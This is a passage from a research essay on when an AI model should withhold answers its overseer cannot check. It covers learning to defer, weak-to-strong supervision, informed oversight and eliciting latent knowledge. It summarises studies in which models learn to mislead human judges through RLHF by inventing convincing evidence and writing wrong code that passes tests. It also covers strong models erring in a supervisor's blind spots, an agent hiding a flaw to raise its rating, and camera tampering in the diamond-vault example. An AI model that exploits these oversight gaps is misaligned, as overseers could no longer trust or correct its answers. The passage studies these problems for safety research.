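Learning to defer, in which a model can pass a case to an expert, also takes a second decision-maker into account. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty for passing. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) show in *Predict Responsibly* that this amounts to assuming the other decision-maker does equally well on every case.

In practice, people are better at some cases than at others, and the model should allow for that. In one of the paper's examples, a model is poor at detecting a form of melanoma that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model may do better to make the prediction itself, despite its uncertainty.

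Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a cascade, in which one model can hand a case to a second model at a cost c. If the first model is right with probability p and the second with probability e, the first should hand the case over only when

e − p > c

With c = 0, this is the standard rule for learning to defer to a human expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends it to experts whose accuracy changes over time, but the model still defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right.

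Suppose the model is right with probability 0.97 and the overseer would be right with probability 0.55 if answering the same question unaided. Then e − p is −0.42, so the model keeps the case even if handing it over carries no penalty. It would do the same whether the overseer was careful or lenient, because b does not appear in the rule. In the set-up that Madras and colleagues describe, any prediction the model makes becomes the system's output. Nobody checks these predictions, so a and b are in effect both 1.

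Nor can e stand in for a and b. For the ten-year-old with the finished sudoku, e and b are both close to zero.

The two approaches may also diverge as models improve. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, note that a person can outperform an ideal model only by knowing something the model doesn't, as a doctor who has treated a patient for years might. A model approaching this ideal will hand over fewer cases. But Zhou and colleagues found that false acceptance rates rise with the capability of the model that wrote the answers, so the overseer-limit trigger could fire more often.

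When some mistakes cost more than others, it can be worthwhile to hand a case to a less accurate reviewer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that missing a harmful day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. Suppose the model puts the chance of harm at 5%, and the reviewer is right only 55% of the time. Acting on the model's prediction of a safe day costs 5 units on average. Under the researchers' formula, a review costs about 4.5, so the model should hand over the case even though it is far more accurate than the reviewer. The reviewer catches some of the harmful days the model would miss, and most of the mistakes the reviewer adds are false alarms, which cost much less.

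If only accuracy counts, the advantage disappears. Yu and colleagues prove that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. On their river data, the break-even point was between 90% and 95%. It doesn't matter in either version whether the reviewer could have spotted a mistake in the model's prediction.

### Sure or unsure, checkable or not

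Combining a sure or unsure model with a checkable or uncheckable answer gives four cases, which show where the rules disagree. The figures are again illustrative. The model is either 97% or 60% sure, a wrong answer loses 5 points, and the overseer is careful in the checkable cases and lenient in the uncheckable ones. The own-uncertainty trigger uses Chow's cut-off of 0.833. The overseer-limit trigger uses the release rule with the overseer's probability of 0.6. For learning to defer, the overseer would be right 55% of the time without help.

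| Model | Answer | Own-uncertainty trigger | Overseer-limit trigger | Learning to defer | Value of release at the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (0.97) | Checkable | Release | Release | Keep the case | +0.86 |
| Sure (0.97) | Uncheckable | Release | Abstain | Keep the case | +0.75 |
| Unsure (0.60) | Checkable | Abstain | Release | Keep the case | +0.34 |
| Unsure (0.60) | Uncheckable | Abstain | Abstain | Keep the case | −1.16 |

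When the overseer can't check the answer, learning to defer has the model answer anyway, even if the model is unsure. It treats the overseer much like a doctor who is worse than the model at detecting melanoma. The model's answer may be bad, but it is still the best one available, and the rule doesn't include an option to abstain.

The prose version of the Yang–Mills proof belongs in the second row. Abstaining there gives up about 0.75 points per answer if the model's 0.97 is sound, but avoids a loss of 1.16 if the overseer's 0.6 is closer to the truth. A model that applies both triggers will abstain in three of the four situations, so a developer who adds the overseer-limit trigger should expect to lose some correct answers that the model was sure of.

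When the model is unsure but the overseer can check the answer, the own-uncertainty trigger is too cautious. It withholds the answer even though releasing it is worth +0.34, because the overseer would catch nine out of ten mistakes. A programmer with a thorough set of tests may well prefer a doubtful patch with a warning to no patch. But once the model's probability of being correct drops below 0.36, releasing the answer loses points even with the careful overseer, and this threshold is higher if the overseer's time is scarce.

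## Why a confident model may still need to abstain

Under the overseer-limit trigger, a model withholds an answer that its overseer can't check, even if the model is confident in it. This works only if the model sets its confidence aside, and a model that is 97% sure needs a reason to do that. The argument for doing so starts with what happens as models improve.

Suppose an overseer can check the answers to 400 out of 1,000 questions. An early model is sure of 350 answers, and the overseer can check 300 of them. A later model is sure of 900, including all 400 that the overseer can check. Uncertainty would now lead the model to abstain on 100 questions instead of 650, but the number of confident answers the overseer can't check has risen from 50 to 500. The same thing will happen whenever a model improves faster than the people and tools that check it.

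The 500 answers would cause little worry if the model's confidence were as reliable on them as it is elsewhere, but developers can train and test confidence only on questions that somebody can mark. If 97% of the answers a model gives with 97% confidence prove right, that result covers only the questions tested, and applying it to any others is extrapolation. Such extrapolation can fail badly, as happened when P(IK) was moved from science questions to grade-school maths.

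A careful model could allow for this. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that it is right only half the time on questions nobody can mark, and that otherwise its 97% holds. Its overall probability of being right is then

(1 − q) × 0.97 + q × 0.5 = 0.97 − 0.47q

With the lenient overseer and a penalty of 5, the cut-off for releasing an answer was 0.825, so the model should abstain once q exceeds about 0.31. Chow's cut-off for the same penalty is 0.833, which the model falls below sooner, once q exceeds 0.29. A model that fully accounted for this doubt would therefore already abstain under the own-uncertainty trigger.

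A separate trigger for abstaining, based on whether the overseer can check the answer, is needed only if real models' confidence doesn't already reflect this. A model may stay confident on questions unlike those that developers used to train and test it. The separate trigger doesn't rely on the model noticing the difference.

A model can also learn errors from its supervisor and be confident in them. If annotators mislabel one answer in ten at random, the model will mostly learn the right rule, with some doubt. If they all use the same outdated formula for a drug dose, their labels will be consistent, so the model will learn that formula with confidence. Testing its calibration against the same annotators' labels will then make its confidence appear justified.

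Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how often a strong model is confidently wrong where its supervisor is unsure. A weak Llama model labelled which of two replies to a prompt was better, and a stronger Llama model learned from the labels. They counted errors in which the strong model scored the better reply below 0.25 while the weak model's score was between 0.25 and 0.75. These made up less than 8% of the strong model's errors in six of the eight combinations of training method and dataset, but 16.2% and 45.7% in the other two.

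The share was larger when the strong model's scores were more spread out. This partly results from how the share is measured, since a model whose scores all lie near 0.5 can't produce one below 0.25. So confident errors in a supervisor's blind spots do occur, but eight settings with one family of models can't show how common they are in general.

### Certainty does not transfer

Even if the model's confidence is entirely justified, the overseer may have no way to reach the same confidence. The cryptographic function SHA-256 provides an example. It turns any input into a string of 256 bits. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output.

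Suppose the task is to supply a string that SHA-256 produces from some input that begins with 111 and is at most 128 bits long. The producer picks such an input, runs the function and submits the output, so it is certain that its string is good. The overseer sees 256 ones and zeros in no apparent order and couldn't tell them from the results of 256 coin tosses, which would almost certainly fail the requirement. A cleverer overseer would do no better, because being clever doesn't help anyone run the function backwards.

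For this overseer, a and b are equal, so its acceptance of a string provides no evidence that the string is good. Training on the overseer's verdicts would make matters worse, because the good string and the coin tosses would earn the same reward and the coin tosses take less work.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer who rewards another agent's output may need to know what that agent knew when it produced the output. In the SHA-256 example, the producer can solve this by submitting its input along with the string. The overseer can then run the function on that input and compare the result with the string in a fraction of a second. An answer that cannot be checked on its own may be easy to check when the right evidence comes with it.

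Christiano suggested training an agent to provide such evidence. Saunders describes the idea in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The agent chooses both an action and an explanation, and its reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out that a problem arises when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the overseer would give a flawed plan 8 points without knowing about the flaw and 2 points after learning of it, while a full explanation earns at most 3 points. The agent then earns 8 points by hiding the flaw and at most 5 by explaining it.

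Sometimes a model has no evidence to give its overseer. In the reverse of the task, a good string is one that SHA-256 does not produce from any short input beginning with 111. The producer can toss a coin 256 times and be practically certain of success, because so few of the possible strings fail. But it has no input to show the overseer, who can't tell whether the string came from coin tosses or from a forbidden input. Claims that something is absent often have this problem. For example, a model may know that it put no hidden message in a picture, but the overseer can't confirm this from the picture alone.

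### Errors where the supervisor cannot see them

A supervisor's limits may also influence where a strong model goes wrong. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this on models that are now old, starting with GPT-2 and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. For each question, the models were given a prompt and two replies and had to pick the less harmful reply.

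The researchers trained a copy of each model on correct labels to find out what the model knew. They counted a question as known if the copy gave the correct answer a confidence of at least 0.75. They were most interested in questions that the strong model knew but the weak model did not.

They then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels, first with harmlessness as the only goal and then with a conflicting goal as well. In the "explicit conflict" setting, training rewarded the strong model whenever it made a harmful choice. In the "implicit conflict" setting, the strong model also learned from examples of helpful replies, since being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless. With either conflict, the strong model got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly when harmlessness was the only goal. The deception score is the share of these new errors that fall on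 questions the strong model knew and the weak model didn't. If the strong model makes 100 new errors and 30 are on such questions, the score is 0.3.

Yang and colleagues argue that performance on such questions should be the last to decline, because the strong model is sure of the answers and the supervisor can't notice the decline. In the first experiments, however, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores rose when only the strong model became more capable and fell when only the supervisor improved. The pattern also appeared when the strong model was given only the supervisor's preferred reply, without the supervisor's confidence, and in later tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

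A small additional experiment tested abstention directly, with refusing unanswerable questions as the main goal and being helpful as the conflicting goal. Some of the losses again fell on questions that only the strong model could handle, although the experiment used just 400 training examples and GPT-2 models.

The experiments did not measure whether the strong model works out what its supervisor doesn't know and deliberately misbehaves in those areas, as the word "deception" suggests. Simpler explanations may account for much of the effect.

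The deception score would rise somewhat with stronger models even if losses were scattered randomly. If 30% of all questions are known only to the strong model, then 30% of random losses will fall on them, and this share grows as the strong model improves. Yang and colleagues checked this with the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor. The deception score grew faster than the share of such questions, so chance doesn't fully explain the trend. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

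But these answers may also be the easiest to lose. The strong model learned from a supervisor that was often wrong or guessing on such questions, so it may have got them right only narrowly. The paper's worked example fits this explanation. A user asks about ways to steal electricity from a utility company. The copy of the strong model trained on correct labels gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.99. The copy trained on the weak model's labels gave it 0.53, which is close to a tie, and adding the helpfulness goal lowered this to 0.30, making the model's answer wrong.

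Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they kept only the labels on which the supervisor was both right and confident, but the scores didn't fall. They suggest that strong models may infer their supervisor's weak areas from the mix of examples that remain. The filtering may also have left the strong model with no training on questions the supervisor didn't know, so that its answers there were as easy to disrupt as before. In the second remedy, called bootstrapping, the weak model supervised a medium-sized one, which then supervised the strong one. This lowered the scores consistently, but only to a limited extent.

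Even without a conflicting goal, strong models trained on weak labels made errors on these questions that copies trained on correct labels avoided. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels here. Lang and colleagues, whose method lets a strong model overrule its supervisor when the model is confident, list the problem as unsolved.

Where a model's errors fall matters more to the decision to abstain than its intent. If a strong model's errors are concentrated on questions its supervisor can't judge, the supervisor's approval will make the model seem more reliable than it is, even if the model has no inclination to deceive.

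### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people instead of weak models judge a language model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

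For the reading task, the training signal came from one of two reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate an answer. One learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the signal was whether the code passed two simple tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests too.

| Task and training signal | Judges' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after | Change in approval |
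|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, the models' answers were hardly any more accurate, but people approved of them more often. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. People still tried as hard as before, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

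The judges' comments and the answers themselves show that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely on their tests, and some of these programs passed them all. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

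However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the experiment when they examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published on ICLR Blogposts. During training on the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. In the critics' runs, the trained models gave the same letter as their answer about 98% of the time. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

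Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. They didn't repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They also don't dispute that training on people's approval can encourage a model to mislead them.

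The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They are more useful for seeing what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. The critics' main correction was to give the judge the passage, which made the answers checkable. No such correction is possible when an answer is beyond everyone who could judge it. Still, an uninformative judge doesn't always produce a misleading model. When Chandna and colleagues reinstated the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

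### Better models and the same tests

As models become more capable, their wrong answers can become harder to catch, even if nobody trains them to please a judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with simple tests, and used a larger set of tests to identify the wrong programs. Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the simple tests 1.5% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o's. Across all 17 models, this rate had an almost perfect positive correlation with ability. The result confirms an earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues, and it held for ten models on a second set of programming problems.

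The likely reason, as with the AI judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, such as a bug that appears only on unusual inputs that a simple test doesn't include. The models in both experiments are now old, but this explanation isn't specific to them.

Results differed for reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a pass or fail. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers higher, both right and wrong. But resetting the score this way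 requires answers from the new model that somebody knows are right, and nobody has such answers beyond the competence boundary.

Adding more judges doesn't always help. A third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on a set of difficult science questions, majority voting cut that share by a quarter. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but judges trained on similar data may make the same ones.

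A model with a higher false acceptance rate can still give more reliable accepted answers if it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a weaker model gets 10% of programs right, a stronger one gets 90% right, and the tests pass every right program. Out of 1,000 programs from each, about 14 wrong ones from the weaker model pass, compared with 31 from the stronger. But wrong programs make up 12% of the weaker model's passing programs and only 3% of the stronger model's. An overseer would be right to prefer a passing program from the stronger model, even though that model's mistakes are harder to catch.

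### The case for believing the model

This supports the main objection to the overseer-limit trigger. If a model is honest and well calibrated, the overseer can adopt its stated confidence, say 97%, as their own, and the two probabilities no longer differ.

People rely on many judgements they can't check. A chess player may follow an engine's advice without seeing why the move is good, because the engine has won so many games. Suppose a model has given 10,000 answers with 97% confidence to questions that people can check, and 9,700 were right. If its next 100 answers at that confidence are about as reliable, withholding them would lose about 97 right answers to avoid about three wrong ones.

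There is also no obvious reason for the model's accuracy to fall at the competence boundary. The boundary depends on the overseer, and a question doesn't get harder for the model because a particular doctor lacks the time to check the answer. Other doctors may have marked thousands of similar answers, and the model's record on those is still evidence of its accuracy.

That last point holds only for some kinds of limits. When an overseer lacks time or training that others have, somebody has labels for similar questions, and developers can test the model's confidence on those questions. When nobody can determine the answer, nobody has labels for questions beyond what the overseer can check. The model's accuracy might well change on those questions, and nobody would notice. This problem doesn't arise for the chess engine, because every game has a result.

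There is little direct evidence on whether a good record on easier questions carries over to harder ones. P(IK)'s failure concerned a change of subject, and grade-school maths is well within human ability. Iyengar's work gives an indirect reason to be wary of averages. On the difficult science questions, the rates at which AI judges accepted right and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty. A forecast that used average rates predicted that taking nine verdicts instead of one would raise success by 10 percentage points when the system had 64 answers to choose from. The real gain was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 predicted by a forecast that used each question's own rates.

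This problem concerns judges' records, but it could also arise with the answering model's confidence. A model that is right 99% of the time on easy questions and 80% on hard ones may have an excellent overall record if most of the questions people could mark were easy.

In another test, Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers. Confidence was moderate on facts the models knew and highest on questions about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The AUROCs were between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that when one of two answers was right and the other wrong, the model was more confident in the wrong one about two times in three. These are small models, and leading ones may do much better, but the result shows that a model can state moderate, sensible confidence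 on familiar facts and still state very misleading confidence elsewhere.

### What an overseer can learn from text alone

The objection also assumes that the overseer can tell whether the model is honest. Mason and Anand prove two results about an overseer who sees only a model's text output.

The first concerns a model that sees the question but has no access to the state of the world. The example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to report the conclusion if the study exists and to abstain if it doesn't. Suppose honesty means giving the right response at least 90% of the time in each case. No model can do this, because the question is the same in both cases, so the model answers and abstains at the same rates in both. Each rate would have to be at least 90%, for a total of at least 180%.

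This result is less damaging than it looks because it assumes the model would be the same whether or not Dr. Yamamoto's study existed. A real model's training data would probably differ between the two cases.

The second result allows the model to look things up. The overseer has a limited budget for checking, and verifying a certain plausible answer costs more than the budget in both worlds. The proof then takes a few steps:

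1. The overseer sees the same question and the same answer in both worlds, with no result from a check.
2. The reward depends only on what the overseer sees, so it is also the same.
3. Training adjusts the model in the same way in both worlds.
4. These rewards therefore can't teach the model to give the answer where it is true and abstain where it isn't.

Making the model larger doesn't help, nor does adding a second judge who sees only what the first one passes on. The result assumes that the overseer sees only text, that checking takes too many resources, and that the same answer could be true or false. Mason and Anand also limit it to supervision of a model in use, where each check has to fit a budget. They exclude training data that people prepare in advance with as much time as they like.

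That exclusion means the proof doesn't refute the objection, since a model might learn to be honest on questions that people can check and stay honest on questions they can't. But the proof does show how much the objection depends on this generalization. An overseer can't reward honest answers over dishonest ones on uncheckable questions, so if honesty fails to carry over, this kind of supervision won't reveal or correct the failure.

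An overseer can get around the result by looking at more than the text. Mason and Anand used the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many next words seem about equally likely and low when one stands out. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, the models gave an acceptable response 75.8% of the time. Checking the 30% of responses ranked most suspicious by entropy, and replacing invented answers with abstentions, raised this to 90.2%. Choosing which responses to check by length raised it to 87.6%, so entropy had only a modest advantage. Entropy also failed on citations, because the models invented references more fluently than they recalled real ones.

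These doubts also apply to the overseer-limit trigger. If an overseer can't tell whether a model reports its confidence honestly, they can't be sure the model will honestly report its estimate of their limits either. The trigger protects against a model that is sincere but mistaken, but a model trying to mislead its overseer can decline to apply it.

### When the overseer-limit trigger is needed

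The trigger is redundant if someone with more time or better tools can audit a random sample of the model's confident answers to the same kind of question. The sample need not be large. Suppose the auditor makes no mistakes and finds no errors in n answers. If the model's true accuracy were only r, the chance of this result would be rⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the accuracy is above r.

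For the lenient overseer, who sets a penalty of 5 for each wrong answer, the model's accuracy has to be above 0.825. Sixteen clean audits are enough to show this, because 0.825¹⁶ is about 0.046. With a penalty of 50, the required accuracy rises to 0.979 and the number of clean audits to about 143. After that, the overseer has good reason to adopt the model's high probability for similar answers, and withholding those answers would mostly discard correct ones. The audits have to be recent, and a new version of the model needs new audits.

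This approach suits a hospital that wants a model to read thousands of similar scans, even if no doctor has time to check each one, but not a 1,147-page proof, which has no large group of similar answers to sample from and might take specialists months to audit. For such answers, developers could instead record the model's confidence now and score it when better tools make the answers checkable, as happened within two months with the Yang–Mills proof. Until they have enough of those scores, relying on the model's confidence in the next long proof means extrapolating from answers that were easier to check.

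The trigger is most useful when nobody can do such audits and a wrong answer would do serious harm. The need for it is greater if training rewarded the model for winning approval from people who couldn't check its answers, since what those people accept may have shaped both its errors and its confidence. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, an overseer may reasonably accept the model's answer even without audits.

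## What a model must represent about its overseer

To apply the overseer-limit trigger, a model needs to estimate the probability that its overseer will accept its answer if the answer is right (a) and if it is wrong (b). Both probabilities vary with the subject, the answer and the circumstances of the check, so the model has to work them out from more basic facts about the overseer.

Suppose a model has analysed a drug trial and concluded that the drug prevents heart attacks. A cardiologist has 20 minutes to accept or reject the analysis.

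### Ability and difficulty

The cardiologist knows much more about heart disease than about statistics, so the model needs a separate estimate of ability for each subject. Test designers relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a question with the Rasch formula, which *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) uses to estimate how hard questions are for learners:

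P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's ability, β is the difficulty of the question and P is the probability of success. If θ and β are equal, P is 0.5. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose the cardiologist's θ is 2 in cardiology and −1 in statistics. On questions of difficulty 0, the formula gives an 88% chance of success in cardiology and 27% in statistics. A model that used the average ability of 0.5 would predict 62% for both. It would then tend to withhold too many medical conclusions and release too many statistical ones.

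A model needs to know more than that its overseer is weaker overall. Mahran (2026) points out in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that each of two agents may distinguish cases that the other confuses, so a cardiologist who is weaker overall may still see a medical problem that the model missed.

The model must also represent how hard the answer is to check, separately from how hard it is to find. Suppose an overseer has an ability of 0, and a problem's answer has a difficulty of 2 to find and −1 to check. The overseer would solve the problem about 12% of the time but check an answer correctly about 73% of the time. A model that used only the first figure would withhold answers that the overseer could usually judge. In the reversed SHA-256 task, by contrast, the coin-toss string is easy to produce but impossible for the overseer to check.

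How hard an answer is to check also depends on the overseer's method. The AI checkers that Zhou and colleagues tested often compared an answer with their own solution. In 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake. For an overseer who works this way, checking is about as hard as solving, and the 73% in the example would fall towards 12%.

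### The most tempting wrong answer

The Rasch formula gives each question a single difficulty, but false acceptance depends on which wrong answer the overseer sees. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17% when a stronger model wrote them, although the problems were the same. To reproduce that drop, the formula would need a difficulty 2.3 units higher for the stronger model's answers.

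The model therefore has to think of wrong answers it might have given and estimate whether each would pass. In the drug trial, the cardiologist would immediately notice a table with more heart attacks than patients. A less obvious mistake would be to leave out patients who stopped taking the drug. If many of them stopped because their health was getting worse, the drug would look better than it is. Every figure would be correct for the patients included, and the cardiologist might well accept the analysis. A model that considered only crude mistakes would set b too low.

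For an honest model, b in the release rule is the overseer's false acceptance rate averaged over the mistakes the model is likely to make. If the model might choose its errors to get past the overseer, b should instead be the false acceptance rate for the most tempting wrong answer, as in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's standard for a certified review.

A single probability of a correct verdict also doesn't show whether the overseer leans towards accepting or rejecting answers. Suppose half the answers are right. An overseer who accepts 73% of right answers (a = 0.73) and 27% of wrong ones (b = 0.27) gives the correct verdict 73% of the time. An overseer with a = 0.98 and b = 0.52 is correct equally often but accepts almost twice as many wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

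Such leanings can also distort measurements of difficulty. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) discusses people who judge whether two images show the same face. Many pairs can appear harder for trained examiners than for students only because the two groups use the response scale differently.

The formula also fits yes-or-no verdicts poorly, because P falls towards zero as difficulty rises, while an overseer who tosses a coin is still right half the time. The formula is most useful as a rough guide to a, which tends to fall as problems get harder. The model has to estimate b separately, by considering particular wrong answers.

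### Time, tools and unnoticed failures

A cardiologist with a week, the trial's raw data and a statistician to consult could check far more than one with 20 minutes and a printed summary. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the information an AI judge receives matters more than the choice of judge. Giving a language model access to the source material increased its error detection rate by 32 percentage points. When the source was arranged as a graph linking claims to evidence, a small program that only tests whether a statement follows from a text found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model. The program also raised a quarter fewer false alarms.

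The wrong material can make a judge worse. A plausible but incorrect document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The model must therefore represent whether the cardiologist has trial data and whether it is the right data.

Helpers also differ in how much they add. According to Mahran, another checker helps a group only if they can tell apart cases that everyone already in the group confuses. A second cardiologist would probably overlook the missing patients too, while a statistician might ask about them.

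Overseers are more likely to accept a wrong answer when they don't notice that their check was inadequate, because if they knew, they could reject the answer or ask for help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a security camera whose software has a hundred weaknesses. An attacker exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working normally. All three checks were sound, and nothing in their results suggests that the observer missed a weakness.

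Mahran likewise notes that, in evaluation generally, a pass from a judge who can't make the necessary distinctions looks just like a pass from one who can. A model should therefore estimate how often its overseer would notice that they can't judge an answer. Suppose an overseer catches 40 out of 100 wrong answers and can't judge the other 60. If they notice this for 45 of the 60 and reject those answers, they accept the remaining 15, and b is 0.15. If they never notice, they accept all 60, and b is 0.60.

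The model will usually be uncertain about all of this. With p = 0.6 and a penalty of 5, releasing an answer was worth +0.34 with the careful overseer and −1.16 with the lenient one. A model that doesn't know which overseer it has should release the answer only if it is at least 77% sure that the overseer is careful.

If both are equally likely, releasing the answer scores −0.41 on average, so the model should abstain, which scores zero. If it could first find out which overseer it has, it would release the answer only to the careful one and gain 0.17 on average. A model that kept only an average value for b would still abstain, but it could not calculate the benefit of asking the cardiologist who else will review the analysis.

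### Why predicting the verdict is not enough

A model might know all this and use it only to predict whether the overseer will accept its answer. If it is 97% sure of the answer, it should expect the careful overseer to accept with probability 0.88 and the lenient one with probability 0.90. The careful overseer catches 90% of wrong answers and the lenient one only 15%, but the predictions are almost the same because they mostly reflect the case in which the model is right. To apply the overseer-limit trigger, the model has to suppose that its answer is wrong and ask whether the verdict would change.

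Christiano and colleagues describe a closely related problem, using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show if it carries out a plan, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. The system's predictions would account for the tampering, but people watching the video couldn't see it.

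The developers therefore train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter could do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out, in terms people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator fits the training data better because it repeats their mistakes.

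The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, about a competition for solutions to this problem, compares two situations with identical videos. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The direct translator reports that the diamond is there only in the first, while the human simulator reports that it is there in both. For a person who sees only these videos, a and b are equal.

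A model that applies the overseer-limit trigger has to predict what the overseer would conclude in both situations and detect that the conclusion is the same. A human simulator makes the same kind of prediction, but it fails as a reporter because it gives that prediction as its answer. The model also has to keep track of its own belief about what happened. If it tracks only the overseer's predicted belief about the diamond, it can't detect when the overseer is wrong.

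Another example from the competition shows how a model could find the overseer's competence boundary. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera, playing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and does this faster on each attempt. The camera catches the movement on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator reports a theft every time, while the human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth. The boundary lies between the ninth and tenth attempts, where their answers begin to differ.

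Training a model to be a direct translator is an unsolved problem. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos match. ARC objects that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would vary, but they wouldn't depend on whether the diamond was there. ARC received 197 proposals and describes counterexamples to the main types. It wants methods that work even in the worst case, so a counterexample shows that a method could fail but gives little idea of how often it would.

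### Keeping two beliefs apart

Language models learn to predict text by many authors who disagree with one another. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that this leads them to infer what a particular author believes. He illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three groups of authors. One group believed one set of claims, another believed a different set, and the third believed both, even where they conflicted. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's group from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

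Andreas concludes that a model trained on text by authors who disagree may have no belief of its own about a claim, only the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating. That would be a serious problem for the overseer-limit trigger, which compares the overseer's belief with the model's.

Later experiments suggest that models do keep track of the facts separately. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. Probes of the models' activations could usually still recover the right answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

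In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and doesn't see a colleague replace it with almond milk. The researchers could decode both what was in the pitcher and what Noor believed from the activations of a model with 7 billion parameters. Many parts of the model carried information about the facts, but only a small group in the middle layers represented Noor's belief well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of other people's beliefs are more fragile than those of the facts, and can change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

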